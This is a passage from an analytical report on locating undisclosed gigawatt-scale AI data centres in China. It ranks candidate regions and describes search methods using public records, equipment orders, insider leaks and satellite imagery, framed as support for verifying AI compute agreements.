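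The chips would fill only part of it. TechNode, relaying Bloomberg, gives an initial plan for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. Scaled from the 950DTs that Epoch expects in Building 6 at Horinger, they would need

$$160{,}000 \times \frac{135\ \text{MW}}{76{,}000} \approx 284\ \text{MW}$$

of IT power, or about 370 MW in total, and would provide some 78,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of the computing capacity of a gigawatt site with today's Huawei chips. Even so, 160,000 is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and TechNode notes that the schedule depends on Huawei's production.

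DeepSeek reportedly intends to use these chips for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train on them. That is believable given its earlier trouble training on Ascends. But the 950DT can do both, so DeepSeek could start training on these chips without changing anything visible from above.

ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) wrongly puts the planned site 350 km north-east of Beijing, although Ulanqab is north-west of the city. The mistake could send a search towards Chifeng, which is also in Inner Mongolia and also has plenty of wind farms.

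### The other clusters

**Horinger**, outside Hohhot, is a data-centre cluster started by state telecom companies. China Telecom began building there in 2011 and China Mobile followed. Several national banks have planned data centres in the same district. Huawei's site is the main AI facility there that outsiders have measured. Epoch AI projects that it will grow from 170 MW of IT power to 351 MW by early 2028, and mentions an unconfirmed report that it could eventually have 50 buildings. Only two of the site's three zones have the cooling capacity of an AI data centre, so even a single company's campus can mix AI and ordinary computing.

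**Gui'an** has data centres for Huawei, Tencent, Apple and the state telecom companies. Huawei's largest is there, and The Straits Times describes it as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge. Without the hum, a visitor might mistake it for a university or a theme park, so chillers and generators would be better clues than the architecture. Gui'an's total power is unclear because companies in Guizhou tend to publish numbers of servers, which are a poor guide to power.

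The **Zhangjiakou** cluster is split between two districts. Zhangbei, in the north, has wind farms and a big Alibaba site, while Huailai borders Beijing and has attracted Tencent, Chindata and the telecom companies. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that the Alibaba site has 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger gets two and a half times as much computing from almost the same power because Alibaba's site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls.

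**Zhongwei**, in Ningxia, was one of the smaller and slower clusters when Sinocities surveyed it in 2024, and most of its announced data centres belonged to the telecom companies. Jinko Power's planned one-gigawatt centre would move Zhongwei from the bottom of the list to near the top.

**Qingyang**, in the east of Gansu, was also small in 2024. Kingsoft Cloud had invested there, and Huawei and the telecom companies had plans. In Beijing that year, a data-centre executive told Jamestown's author that his firm had set up a subsidiary in Qingyang, probably to train AI models on Nvidia chips that the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Qingyang matters here mainly as an example of a hidden user in an official cluster, though the evidence is one anonymous interview.

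| Cluster | Main occupants | Power | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | VNET, Envision, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Apple | About 1,030 MW on average in 2026, all data centres | VNET to 700 MW and Galaxy to 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027; DeepSeek's gigawatt |
| Horinger | Huawei, state telecom companies, banks | 170 MW of IT power at Huawei's site | 351 MW by early 2028 |
| Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent, Apple, state telecom companies | Unclear | Continuing |
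| Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, Tencent, Chindata, state telecom companies | 169 MW of IT power at Alibaba's Zhangbei site | Mainly in Huailai |
| Zhongwei | State telecom companies | Unclear | Jinko Power's planned gigawatt |
| Qingyang | Kingsoft Cloud, state telecom companies | Unclear | Unclear |

### Inside a cluster or far from one

Anyone trying to hide a gigawatt site would have to decide whether to build it among other data centres or far from them.

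The strongest argument for choosing a cluster is that a new data centre there would not look unusual. Ulanqab has 22 computing projects under construction, with an average of about 1,400 workers each, and trucks full of chillers arrive all the time. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes farmland giving way to data centres, so another cleared field would attract little attention. Ulanqab also has substations, engineers and suppliers close by, including a factory that ships about 200 server cabinets a day.

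Many people also see the sites in a cluster, but most of them couldn't say much about what a site is for. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* reports that CNN's reporters in Ulanqab could read company names on the buildings and talk to shopkeepers, and that they watched guards scan workers' faces at the gates. An electrician, for example, may know how many transformers he connected, but he usually won't know whose model will run on the chips.

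The advantage of a remote site is that fewer people would look at it. Few journalists would pass by, and the authorities could close the only road. Analysts take fewer high-resolution images of empty country than of a famous cluster, where Epoch would probably notice a new building within months. If a treaty ever allowed inspectors into China, they would start with the known clusters, so a developer who wanted to avoid inspection would have a good reason to build elsewhere.

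However, the remote site would need all its infrastructure built from scratch. If the nearest suitable substation were 50 km away, three 220 kV lines with towers every 400 metres would need about 375 towers, in a place that previously had no need for them. Thousands of builders would need a camp, and permanent staff would need homes. Officials in Ulanqab estimate that a data centre creates about 100 jobs for every 100 mu (6.7 hectares). At that rate, a campus on the 1,100 mu that VNET has planned would employ around 1,100 people. Jamestown lists the shortage of skilled engineers and the cost of extra fibre among the main limits on remote data centres, even at official hubs with tax breaks.

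An existing cluster looks like the better choice while there is no treaty, because it easily hides who uses the chips and what for. A remote site instead hides the building's existence, but it needs new lines and roads that lead straight to it.

The builders could also compromise by building beside existing heavy industry. An aluminium smelter or a group of coal plants already has large power lines, trucks, guards and waste heat, and gets hardly any foreign visitors. Eastern Xinjiang has many such places.

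### Ranking the regions

The table below turns these comparisons into a search order by giving each region one to five points on each of five criteria. The scores are judgements based on the evidence so far, and another analyst could reasonably change many of them by a point.

- **Power** covers availability, steadiness and price.
- **Cooling and water** covers climate and access to water.
- **Fibre** covers distance from the main routes and existing connections.
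- **Construction** covers workers, suppliers, roads and flat land.
- **Low visibility** is high where a gigawatt site would have similar-looking neighbours and few outside witnesses.

The official clusters get three points for low visibility because they have the neighbours but also the witnesses.

The *cost weights* describe a developer who mainly wants to build cheaply and quickly: 40% for power, 30% for construction, and 10% for each of the others. The *secrecy weights* describe one who would pay a lot to stay unnoticed: 60% for low visibility, 20% for power, 10% for construction, and 5% each for cooling and fibre. A region with five points on everything would score 100. With the cost weights, Ulanqab scores

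$$20 \times (0.4 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 3) = 94$$

| Region | Power | Cooling and water | Fibre | Construction | Low visibility | Cost score (rank) | Secrecy score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 94 (1) | 75 (2) |
| Horinger | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 88 (2) | 73 (3) |
| Gui'an | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 78 (3=) | 68 (5=) |
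| Zhangjiakou | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 78 (3=) | 68 (5=) |
| Eastern Xinjiang | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 76 (5) | 79 (1) |
| Zhongwei | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 70 (6) | 65 (7) |
| Qingyang | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 68 (7=) | 64 (8) |
| Tianwan, on the Jiangsu coast | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 68 (7=) | 41 (10) |
| Sichuan and Yunnan hydropower valleys | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 58 (9) | 71 (4) |
| Tibet | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 30 (10) | 47 (9) |

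**Eastern Xinjiang** moves from fifth place to first when secrecy matters most. It has cheap coal power, large smelters and few independent visitors. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports developers' plans for sites mostly in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. All 39 together would have less than a third of the computing capacity of a gigawatt site with Huawei chips.

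**The hydropower valleys** of Sichuan and Yunnan rise from ninth to fourth. Steep terrain makes them a poor place for an ordinary data centre, but dam projects already involve tunnels, large power lines and restricted access. A site there could discharge its heat into a river, but it would be short of power in the dry season.

**Tibet** scores badly either way. It has cold air and almost no outside witnesses, but it doesn't have a spare gigawatt of power, and a site this large would have nothing similar around it.

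**Tianwan** is on the list because of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China sets up a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station in mid-2026, with a giant data centre and secure housing for researchers. The location suits such a zone because the station's first six reactors have a combined capacity of about 6.6 GW, seawater is available for cooling, and the area has good fibre and plenty of builders. But the zone's location is well known in the scenario, so it relies on security rather than concealment. Tianwan would be a poor place to hide a data centre because an observer would have so few nuclear power stations to check. China's actual data-centre construction in 2026 has mostly been in places like Ulanqab.

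Ulanqab and Horinger are in the top three with both sets of weights, so they are the safest places to start searching. Xinjiang's first place is much less secure. If it had three points for low visibility instead of four, its secrecy score would fall from 79 to 67 and it would drop to sixth. Three points could easily be the right score, because a new power line across open desert is easy to see.

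The ranking can help an observer decide where to spend money on images and analysts' time, but it can't show that any of these regions has a hidden site. A score of 79 doesn't mean a 79% chance of finding one, and the table would look the same if China had none. The table also compares whole regions, although a single county with a spare 500 kV substation could matter more than the regional average. It omits Datong, which would score well.

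The two leading candidates also call for different searches. In eastern Xinjiang, an observer can follow large power lines and check whether each one ends at a known factory or mine. In Ulanqab, most of the large buildings are already documented, so the main task is finding out who paid for them, what was installed in them and who uses them now.

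## Leads from documents, supply chains and people

Most known AI data centres were found because somebody wrote or talked about them. Epoch AI's researchers find sites mainly through company announcements, news, other people's databases and social media, then confirm them with satellite images. For example, they first heard about Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. When they can't find a site in the images, they use AI tools to look for an address, often in a permit.

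A lead of this kind can narrow a search from a province to a single plot. Of the two best-known recent leads in China, one came from public documents and the other from an anonymous person.

### The Xinjiang data centres

In July 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation of data centres planned in China's western deserts. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, reporters examined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and found plans to install more than 115,000 high-end Nvidia chips at over 36 sites. The developers had no American licences to buy them. Operators in Xinjiang intended to put most of the chips in a single compound. If all 115,000 were H200s, they would need about 235 MW of total facility power.

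Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way in Yiwu, a county in eastern Xinjiang, near a solar power station with a tower as tall as the Golden Gate Bridge. The hill behind one of the new buildings had a slogan, in red characters two metres high, about a great future for "data-electricity fusion".

Nobody confirmed that the developers had obtained the chips. The documents showed what the developers intended, and Nvidia objected that posting a web page asking about restricted products is far from building and running a data centre. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, but Bloomberg's other sources were sceptical too. More than a dozen people who had taken part in US government investigations, or knew about them, believed that China had some restricted chips but didn't know of any network that could bring 100,000 of them to one place. Epoch's later estimate of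 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents makes obtaining that many chips look more achievable, but not gathering them at one site.

None of the people familiar with the American investigations had heard of the Xinjiang build-out. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* suggests that the project may have been strictly confidential, but journalists could read its tenders. More likely, investigators were following chips and the people who sell them, and had no reason to read investment approvals from a remote county.

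Public records have also exposed more sensitive projects in the region. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Xinjiang government records from 2024 and 2025 to study the data centres behind the region's mass surveillance. It found that a China Telecom subsidiary runs at least four data centres there and has links to a defence contractor and a state security contractor. A contract for one vocational school specified American processors and graphics cards for a system that tracks students' movements and meals.

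### Z.ai's one-gigawatt site

On 20 July 2026, Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the matter in the first report that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had built a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, the company had by then finished building the site and switched on part of it. Bloomberg's source did not give the location, cost, construction timetable or chip supplier. A day later, Chang cited "people familiar with the matter", who may include the same person. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* noted that Z.ai had not confirmed the details about the chips.

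Outsiders therefore seem to have learned of a gigawatt-class Chinese site only after it had begun operating. VNET took 16 months to go from cleared land to its first working building at Ulanqab. At the same pace, work on Z.ai's site would have started by March 2025 and continued for more than a year before anyone publicly connected it with the company. Governments with their own intelligence may have known sooner. Analysts may also have been looking at the buildings all along under a landlord's name.

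Z.ai would probably have a landlord or partner for a gigawatt site, given its finances. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of about $142 million and research and development spending of about $317 million. At Epoch's American prices, the land, buildings and utilities for a gigawatt site would cost around $9 billion, before any chips. Chinese construction is cheaper, and Z.ai has raised billions of dollars from investors, but the site would still be an enormous purchase for a company of this size. Lü's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026) reports that Xiao Lei, the company's board secretary, told investors that its computing power comes from its own clusters, rented capacity and purchased services.

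The gigawatt figure is probably the most power the site could draw, not a measurement of what it uses. ET Net's *智譜據報建成巨型數據中心支持模型研發* describes it as the site's designed supply capacity and adds that the amount of computing in use is undisclosed. The Korean summary of Bloomberg's report also appears to be mistaken in attributing more than 10,000 chips to this site. According to the other accounts, Z.ai has several clusters with more than 10,000 chips *each*, and these may be elsewhere.

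Z.ai's results announcement gives a better number, a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips for running its models. If each chip drew as much power as an Ascend 910C, the cluster would need about 167 MW of IT power, or 22% of the IT power a gigawatt site can supply. The chips may not be at the new site, since Bloomberg's source said that site was for training.

### What Chinese records contain

A large construction project in China normally creates records at half a dozen offices. An ordinary commercial developer has to publish many of them, but Chinese law exempts state secrets.

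| Record | What it can reveal | If the project is a state secret |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-conservation review | Expected electricity use, sometimes PUE | Officials can approve it without publishing it |
| Environmental assessment | Maps, substation voltage, transformers, generators | The law exempts it from public consultation |
| Land sale | Boundaries, area, buyer, price | The state can allocate land without an auction |
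| Grid plans | New substations and power lines | The new line may still appear, without its customer |
| Tenders | Quantities, suppliers, delivery dates | The bidding law allows direct purchases |
| Company filings | Large contracts, investment, major customers | Listed companies can get permission to withhold details |
| Job advertisements | Town, trades, opening date | The main employer can recruit privately, but its contractors may still advertise |

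The energy-conservation review is the most useful of these for finding a gigawatt load. Chinese rules have long required a separate review for any project that expects to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and a gigawatt site would use about 1,750 times that. An analyst can turn the annual figure into average power:

$$\frac{1.4\ \text{TWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 160\ \text{MW}$$

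This is the size of the first phase in Envision's filing at Ulanqab. Developers often apply for one phase at a time, so a gigawatt site might appear as half a dozen projects of this size, perhaps under different subsidiaries. The analyst would have to notice that the plots are next to each other.

Environmental assessments have the best technical detail. The substation and its high-voltage lines need an assessment whatever they supply, so the Envision subsidiary published the number of transformers and the route of each line. For American data centres, Epoch gets much of its information from air quality permits, which list the number and capacity of the diesel generators.

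Land sale records help confirm who is behind a site. The buyer is often a new company with an uninformative name, but the business register lists its shareholders, and their shareholders in turn. Job advertisements can appear very early. DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab about three months before Bloomberg reported its plan for a gigawatt of capacity there.

State media are also a useful source. The provincial government's website had given the planned size of China Unicom's data centre at Xining, in Qinghai, and in September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed how much of it was finished. According to *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips*, the images revealed that it had nearly 23,000 Chinese chips. Officials wanted to advertise the project as a success, so they disclosed more than most permits would.

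A secret project run by the central government or the army could stay out of nearly all these records. Its power line is the part most likely to appear in them, because the grid company has to plan the local network around a new gigawatt load. A commercial developer with smuggled chips would be easier to find, since it needs ordinary building permits even if it doesn't disclose what the building will hold.

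### Narrowing access from abroad

Foreign researchers can read much less of this material than they could a few years ago. In 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection. Business-register services such as Qichacha restricted users abroad around the same time, and many local government websites block foreign connections. An amended counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", which could include much data-centre research.

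The restrictions have not cut off all access to records, since C4ADS was able to use some from 2025. But they put people in China who help foreign researchers at greater risk, and they make missing documents harder to interpret. If an observer can't find an energy review for a large building, the site may be secret, the county may never have put its files online, or the website may block foreign visitors. Saved copies help by showing which records used to be public, because a record that was public in 2024 and has since disappeared is more interesting than one that never existed.

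### Equipment orders

A gigawatt site needs so much equipment that its suppliers might notice the order even if they don't know the customer. An observer could learn much more from some items than from others.

**Transformers** are a weak lead by themselves, because five 250 MVA units could be enough for the site, and smelters, wind farms and new suburbs use the same models. But each unit weighs well over a hundred tonnes, so delivering one requires a special vehicle and a road permit.

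**Generators and chillers** are more revealing in combination, because few customers other than data centres would buy hundreds of both. Backing up the whole site would take 400 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each. That number is an upper limit, because Epoch finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than their peak power.

**Optical transceivers**, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between chips, point to AI specifically. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 of them in Huawei's 384-chip system, or 18 per chip. A gigawatt site with 460,000 chips would therefore need

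$$460{,}000 \times 18 \approx 8.3\ \text{million transceivers}$$

That is a very large order even for an industry that sells tens of millions a year. Several of the main manufacturers are listed Chinese companies, so their quarterly results might show an unexplained jump in domestic sales. But Huawei could buy the parts for all its systems in bulk, in which case the order would not reveal where any of them went.

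**Chips** are the hardest items to trace to a particular building. Nvidia chips have to cross a border, which may leave a gap in customs statistics or lead to a prosecution in an American court. Huawei's Ascend chips never leave China, so they don't produce this kind of evidence. Smaller Chinese chipmakers disclose more when they sell shares. Enflame, a Shanghai company, had to publicly answer the stock exchange's questions about its products and competitors in *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026). Applicants also normally have to list their largest customers. Huawei, the most likely supplier of a gigawatt site, isn't listed and has no such obligation.

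### Who has the electricity data

The most direct evidence of a hidden gigawatt load would be its electricity meter readings, which the regional grid company holds. The company's control-room operators would know about the load anyway, because they have to balance supply and demand every minute. The grid company is Inner Mongolia Power in Ulanqab and Horinger, State Grid in Xinjiang, and China Southern Power Grid in Guizhou and Yunnan.

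These companies don't publish readings for individual customers. Outsiders see only monthly or yearly totals for a province or city, usually broken down by industry. An average province uses about 39 GW, and if its demand grows by 5% a year, the increase is about 2 GW. A hidden 1 GW data centre would add about half that much, which an analyst couldn't distinguish from the demand of a few new factories.

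Where a city or county publishes statistics, an analyst can compare them with what the local factories produce. If officials recorded the site's electricity as aluminium smelting, the county's metal output should have risen by about 650,000 tonnes, and aluminium traders would know whether it had. This only works if the statistics include the site under some category.

A foreign intelligence agency might get the readings by hacking the grid company or recruiting one of its employees, but an ordinary researcher mostly has to make do with statistical yearbooks.

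### People who know

Insiders can reveal things that can't be learned from permits or meter readings, such as whose model is running. They are central to Baker and colleagues' plan for verifying an AI treaty. Three of the plan's six layers rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes, rather than on devices attached to chips.

The number of people who know about a site makes a large difference. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

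$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose 3,000 people know the site exists, about as many as were working at Abilene in July 2025. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 95%. At one in 10,000 each, it is 26%. If only 100 people know what the site is for, even the higher chance per person gives just under 10% a year. The chances per person are guesses, and they aren't really independent, because one well-publicised arrest could silence everyone. Still, the existence of a gigawatt site is much more likely to leak than its purpose.

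A person willing to talk also needs someone to tell. Chinese citizens who reveal state secrets to foreigners risk long prison sentences, and spying can carry the death penalty. Builders and drivers may not realise that what they have seen matters, but they do post videos of their work and may reveal useful information without meaning to.

Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on a defector known as Curveball, who had invented his story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Bloomberg's source on Z.ai is much more believable, because the company has since reported a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips. But anyone who owned Z.ai shares made money from the story, which could have given the source a motive to exaggerate the site's size.

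### How leads go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat planned capacity as built. China Unicom's Xining centre is meant to reach 20,000 petaflops, but only 3,579, or 18%, were in place when CCTV filmed it. The Information reports the same problem in the United States, where gigawatts of power for AI are arriving much more slowly than they were announced. A tender is somewhat better evidence than an announcement, and a delivery record is better than either.

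Capacity figures also tend to grow as people repeat them. A "one-gigawatt data centre" may have a gigawatt of chips, a gigawatt grid connection with a fifth of the chips installed, or permission to reach a gigawatt in its final phase. Xiao Lei similarly told Z.ai's investors that adding up chips is a poor measure, and that what matters is how many are installed and can run reliably for long periods.

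Double counting is especially likely in clusters. A landlord announces a campus, its subsidiary files for the substation under another name, and the tenant tells investors about the same site as its new computing centre. VNET's campus and ByteDance's investment at Ulanqab could well be the same buildings, and Z.ai's gigawatt might overlap with a campus that analysts have already measured. FAS warns that open lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, so merging several of them can make the problem worse.

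News reports can be double-counted too. Dozens of outlets covered Z.ai's site, but most relayed Bloomberg's one source. Copying also adds errors. investingLive's *Chinese firms plan to deploy approximately 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips* dropped a digit from the 115,000 in the Xinjiang investigation. Place names can also be confused. Yiwu in Xinjiang (伊吾) is spelled the same in English as the much more famous Yiwu (义乌), a trading city 3,000 km away near the east coast.

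Forged documents are rarer, but an observer who pays for leads should expect some. In 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that papers describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. An analyst can check a Chinese tender the same way, by looking up the official who signed it, the company's registration number and the plot of land. If the document describes a finished gigawatt campus, the simplest test is to buy a satellite image of the plot.

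## Searching satellite images and recognising an AI data centre

If a lead narrows the location to a plot of land, an observer can check it with one sharp satellite image. Searching a whole county is harder because sharp images of the area are expensive and show many large buildings. It is cheaper to look for new construction in free, coarse images and buy sharp ones only where something stands out.

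### What each type of image shows

| Images | Pixel size | How often | Price | What they show of a gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Every 5 days | Free | Cleared land, roads, large roofs |
| Daily images, such as Planet Labs' | About 3 m | Nearly every day | Subscription | Separate buildings and stages of construction |
| Sharp commercial images | 30–50 cm | Daily or better, if ordered | From about $15 per km² | Chillers, fans, generators, pylons |
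| Sentinel-1 radar | About 20 m | Every 6–12 days | Free | Large new buildings, even under cloud |
| Commercial radar | 25 cm–1 m | Daily or better, if ordered | Paid | Metal structures and rows of equipment |

The search usually starts with images from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites. CPR (2026), a webinar on tracking data centres, names easy access and frequent updates as the two main advantages of satellite data. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers 100 square metres. The campus VNET has planned at Ulanqab, at 1,100 mu (73 hectares), would fill about 7,300 pixels and be easy to see. Individual pieces of equipment would be hard to see, because even a large air-cooled chiller, about 12 metres long and 2.4 metres wide, covers less than a third of a pixel.

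In a 30-centimetre image, the same chiller is about 40 pixels long and 8 wide, and each of its fans is about 3 pixels across. FAS says that identifying most data-centre equipment requires a resolution of at least 50 centimetres, but that the small fans on chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. Images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent image of one site can cost several thousand dollars.

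Cloud is a serious problem in the south-west. Guiyang and Chengdu get less than half as much sunshine as Beijing. Suppose that only a fifth of Sentinel-2's passes over Guizhou are clear. VNET took 16 months to go from cleared land to a working building, which is time for about 97 passes, and 19 of those would still give a usable image. The chance of two months without one would be

$$0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$$

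and higher in practice, because cloudy weather tends to persist. Cloud would therefore delay the discovery of a large building site by weeks or months but is unlikely to prevent it.

Radar satellites can fill the gaps left by cloud because they send out their own microwaves, which pass through it. Steel frames and walls reflect these strongly, so a new building adds a bright patch to the image. The equipment around the building is harder to recognise because objects such as fans don't have their familiar shape in a radar image. FAS lists radar among the sensors that researchers still need to assess for tracking data centres.

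### Finding new construction

The siting criteria decide how much ground an observer has to cover. Ulanqab's territory is about 54,500 square kilometres, so even at $15 per square kilometre a single set of sharp images would cost about $820,000. All of China would cost $144 million. But a gigawatt site should be fairly close to a 500 kV substation. If a region had 20 suitable substations, sharp images of everything within 10 km of them would cover

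$$20 \times \pi \times (10\ \text{km})^2 \approx 6{,}300\ \text{km}^2$$

and cost about $94,000. The saving carries a risk, because a determined builder could run a line much further. Free images cost nothing extra to extend, so it makes sense to search those over the whole region.

The basic technique is to compare images of the same place on two dates. CPR wrote software that downloads Sentinel-2 images from two periods for any data centre the user chooses. An observer who doesn't know the location would have to run this comparison on every square of the region.

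Loss of vegetation is one sign of new building work. Healthy plants absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, and a standard index called NDVI measures the difference:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{near-infrared} - \text{red}}{\text{near-infrared} + \text{red}}$$

Dense crops score around 0.8 on the vegetation index and bare soil around 0.1. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov tracked the index with Sentinel-2 and found a detectable break at 19 sites when construction began. Fourteen sites lost at least 0.15, with a median loss of 0.35, and the loss stayed within each site's footprint.

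Looking for lost vegetation would work less well in Ulanqab and eastern Xinjiang, the places that matter most here. Ulanqab's grassland is green for only a few months, so an observer should compare one July with another. The desert of eastern Xinjiang has almost no vegetation to lose, so new roads and changes in ground brightness or radar signal are better signs there.

Most cleared land will turn out to be for something else, such as a solar farm, a mine or a housing estate. Many of these can be ruled out once the roofs are on. According to FAS, data halls usually have flat, pale roofs and are the largest buildings in their surroundings. Many Chinese factories and warehouses have blue steel roofs, so a blue roof suggests that a building is not a data centre, but doesn't prove it. Roof area can also mislead anyone used to American sites, because many of the data centres at Ulanqab have several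 storeys and so need less roof for the same number of chips. A building's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow.

An observer can also search by tracing each new power line from a 500 kV substation to its end. Pylons are too thin to see in Sentinel-2 images, but building them leaves access tracks and patches of bare ground, and a line through forest needs a straight cleared strip. Most new lines will end at a wind farm, a town or a known factory. A line that ends at an unexplained building is a strong lead, especially if two or three run there in parallel, as a gigawatt site would need. Tracing lines is also the best way to find a data centre inside an old factory, because converting the building doesn't require clearing land.

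### Ordering sharp images and dating the work

Once a plot looks promising, the observer can compare a sharp image of it with known data centre designs. Companies tend to reuse their designs, which is how Epoch AI's researchers recognised Amazon's site in Mississippi. In Inner Mongolia, the obvious comparisons are VNET's rows of chillers and Huawei's cooling towers at Horinger. The image should also cover the surrounding area, because Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. An image of a circle with that radius would cover 314 square kilometres and cost at least $4,700.

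Older images of the same plot are often more informative than the latest one. FAS divides construction into eight stages:

1. Site clearing
2. Planning of the data halls
3. Foundations
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding
7. Cooling equipment and substations
8. Commissioning

After the foundations are laid and before the roof goes on, the inside of the building is visible from above. FAS suggests that an analyst could then estimate how many rows of racks it will hold. The roof permanently hides the interior, so the analyst needs an archive image from the few months before it was added.

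A data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows how well this works on a 0.1-gigawatt site. FAS found two fenced construction yards in an image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. By 14 October, the day before the announcement, the site's outline was clear even in Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave a more reliable date than the press release.

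Ajman would have been much harder to spot for an observer who didn't know where to look. FAS doubts that satellite images are suitable for finding data centres from scratch, partly because a finished site changes so little. Construction is therefore the best time to find a hidden site. An observer who misses the construction has to recognise the finished building by its equipment.

### The three marks

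Epoch AI relies on three features that distinguish an AI data centre when they occur together.

Cooling equipment usually appears as rows of boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. In blurrier images the fans may look like dark holes. Cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans. The fans at Google's building in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, or 18 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels.

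Backup generators are also boxes in rows, generally along the side of the building, but they are thinner and have no visible fans. Their exhaust stacks are sometimes visible.

The substation is easy to recognise in the United States, where it is usually a grey slab covered in metal frames, cables and transformers. In China it is often indoors. FAS gives several reasons for enclosing a substation, including noise, hot weather and compact switchgear that uses insulating gas. When the substation is indoors, the observer has to follow the power lines, and if they go underground for the last stretch, the final pylon is the best clue. Images taken during construction also help, because the transformers may have stood in the open before the builders finished the walls.

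Any one of these features is common. Hospitals have generators, office towers have chillers, and every large factory needs a substation. The combination rules out most other buildings, though not all of them:

| Building | Cooling | Backup generators | Substation | How to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | A few roof units | Few or none | Small or none | Trucks and loading bays along the walls |
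| Aluminium smelter | Little for its power | Few | Very large | Parallel sheds up to a kilometre long, with fume-cleaning plants |
| Semiconductor factory | Extensive | Some | Large | Gas tanks, chemical stores and wastewater treatment |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Extensive | Usually none | Large | Long, simple sheds or containers |
| Battery station | Small units on each container | None | Large | No large building |
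| Ordinary data centre | Moderate to extensive | Many | Medium to large | Less cooling for its floor area |

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centres in power use and heat. A thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, from the satellite company SatVu (2025) shows cooling systems and substations. American mines can draw as much as 500 MW, according to official statistics cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Miners rarely pay for backup power, because an outage costs them only the income from those hours. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so a large mine there would also have to be kept secret.

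Generators are becoming a less reliable sign of an AI data centre, because the largest AI sites increasingly have too few to cover their peak power. A site with heavy cooling, a large substation and few generators is still a candidate.

### Telling AI from other computing

An ordinary data centre can have all three marks, and the best way to tell it from an AI data centre is the amount of cooling per square metre of floor. VNET's first four buildings at Ulanqab have 221 MW of IT power, or about 55 MW each. If they held standard Chinese racks of 2.5 kW, each building would need 22,000 racks. At about three square metres per rack, including aisles, those would take up 66,000 square metres of floor, or more than nine football pitches. A building with the same cooling and far less floor space must hold much denser equipment, most likely AI servers.

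Koopmanschap and Barten use the same reasoning for smaller sites. A 10 MW AI data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual.

High density doesn't prove that a data centre is used for AI, and low density doesn't rule it out. Supercomputers for weather forecasting are just as dense, though none comes close to a gigawatt, and an operator with plenty of space could spread AI racks thinly across an old hall. A search that requires visible cooling would miss designs like Amazon's, which have no obvious fans outside and which Epoch recognises by the shape of the buildings. If a Chinese developer used a new design without outdoor fans, analysts would have only the generators, the substation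 and the power lines to identify it by.

### Clymer's image classifier

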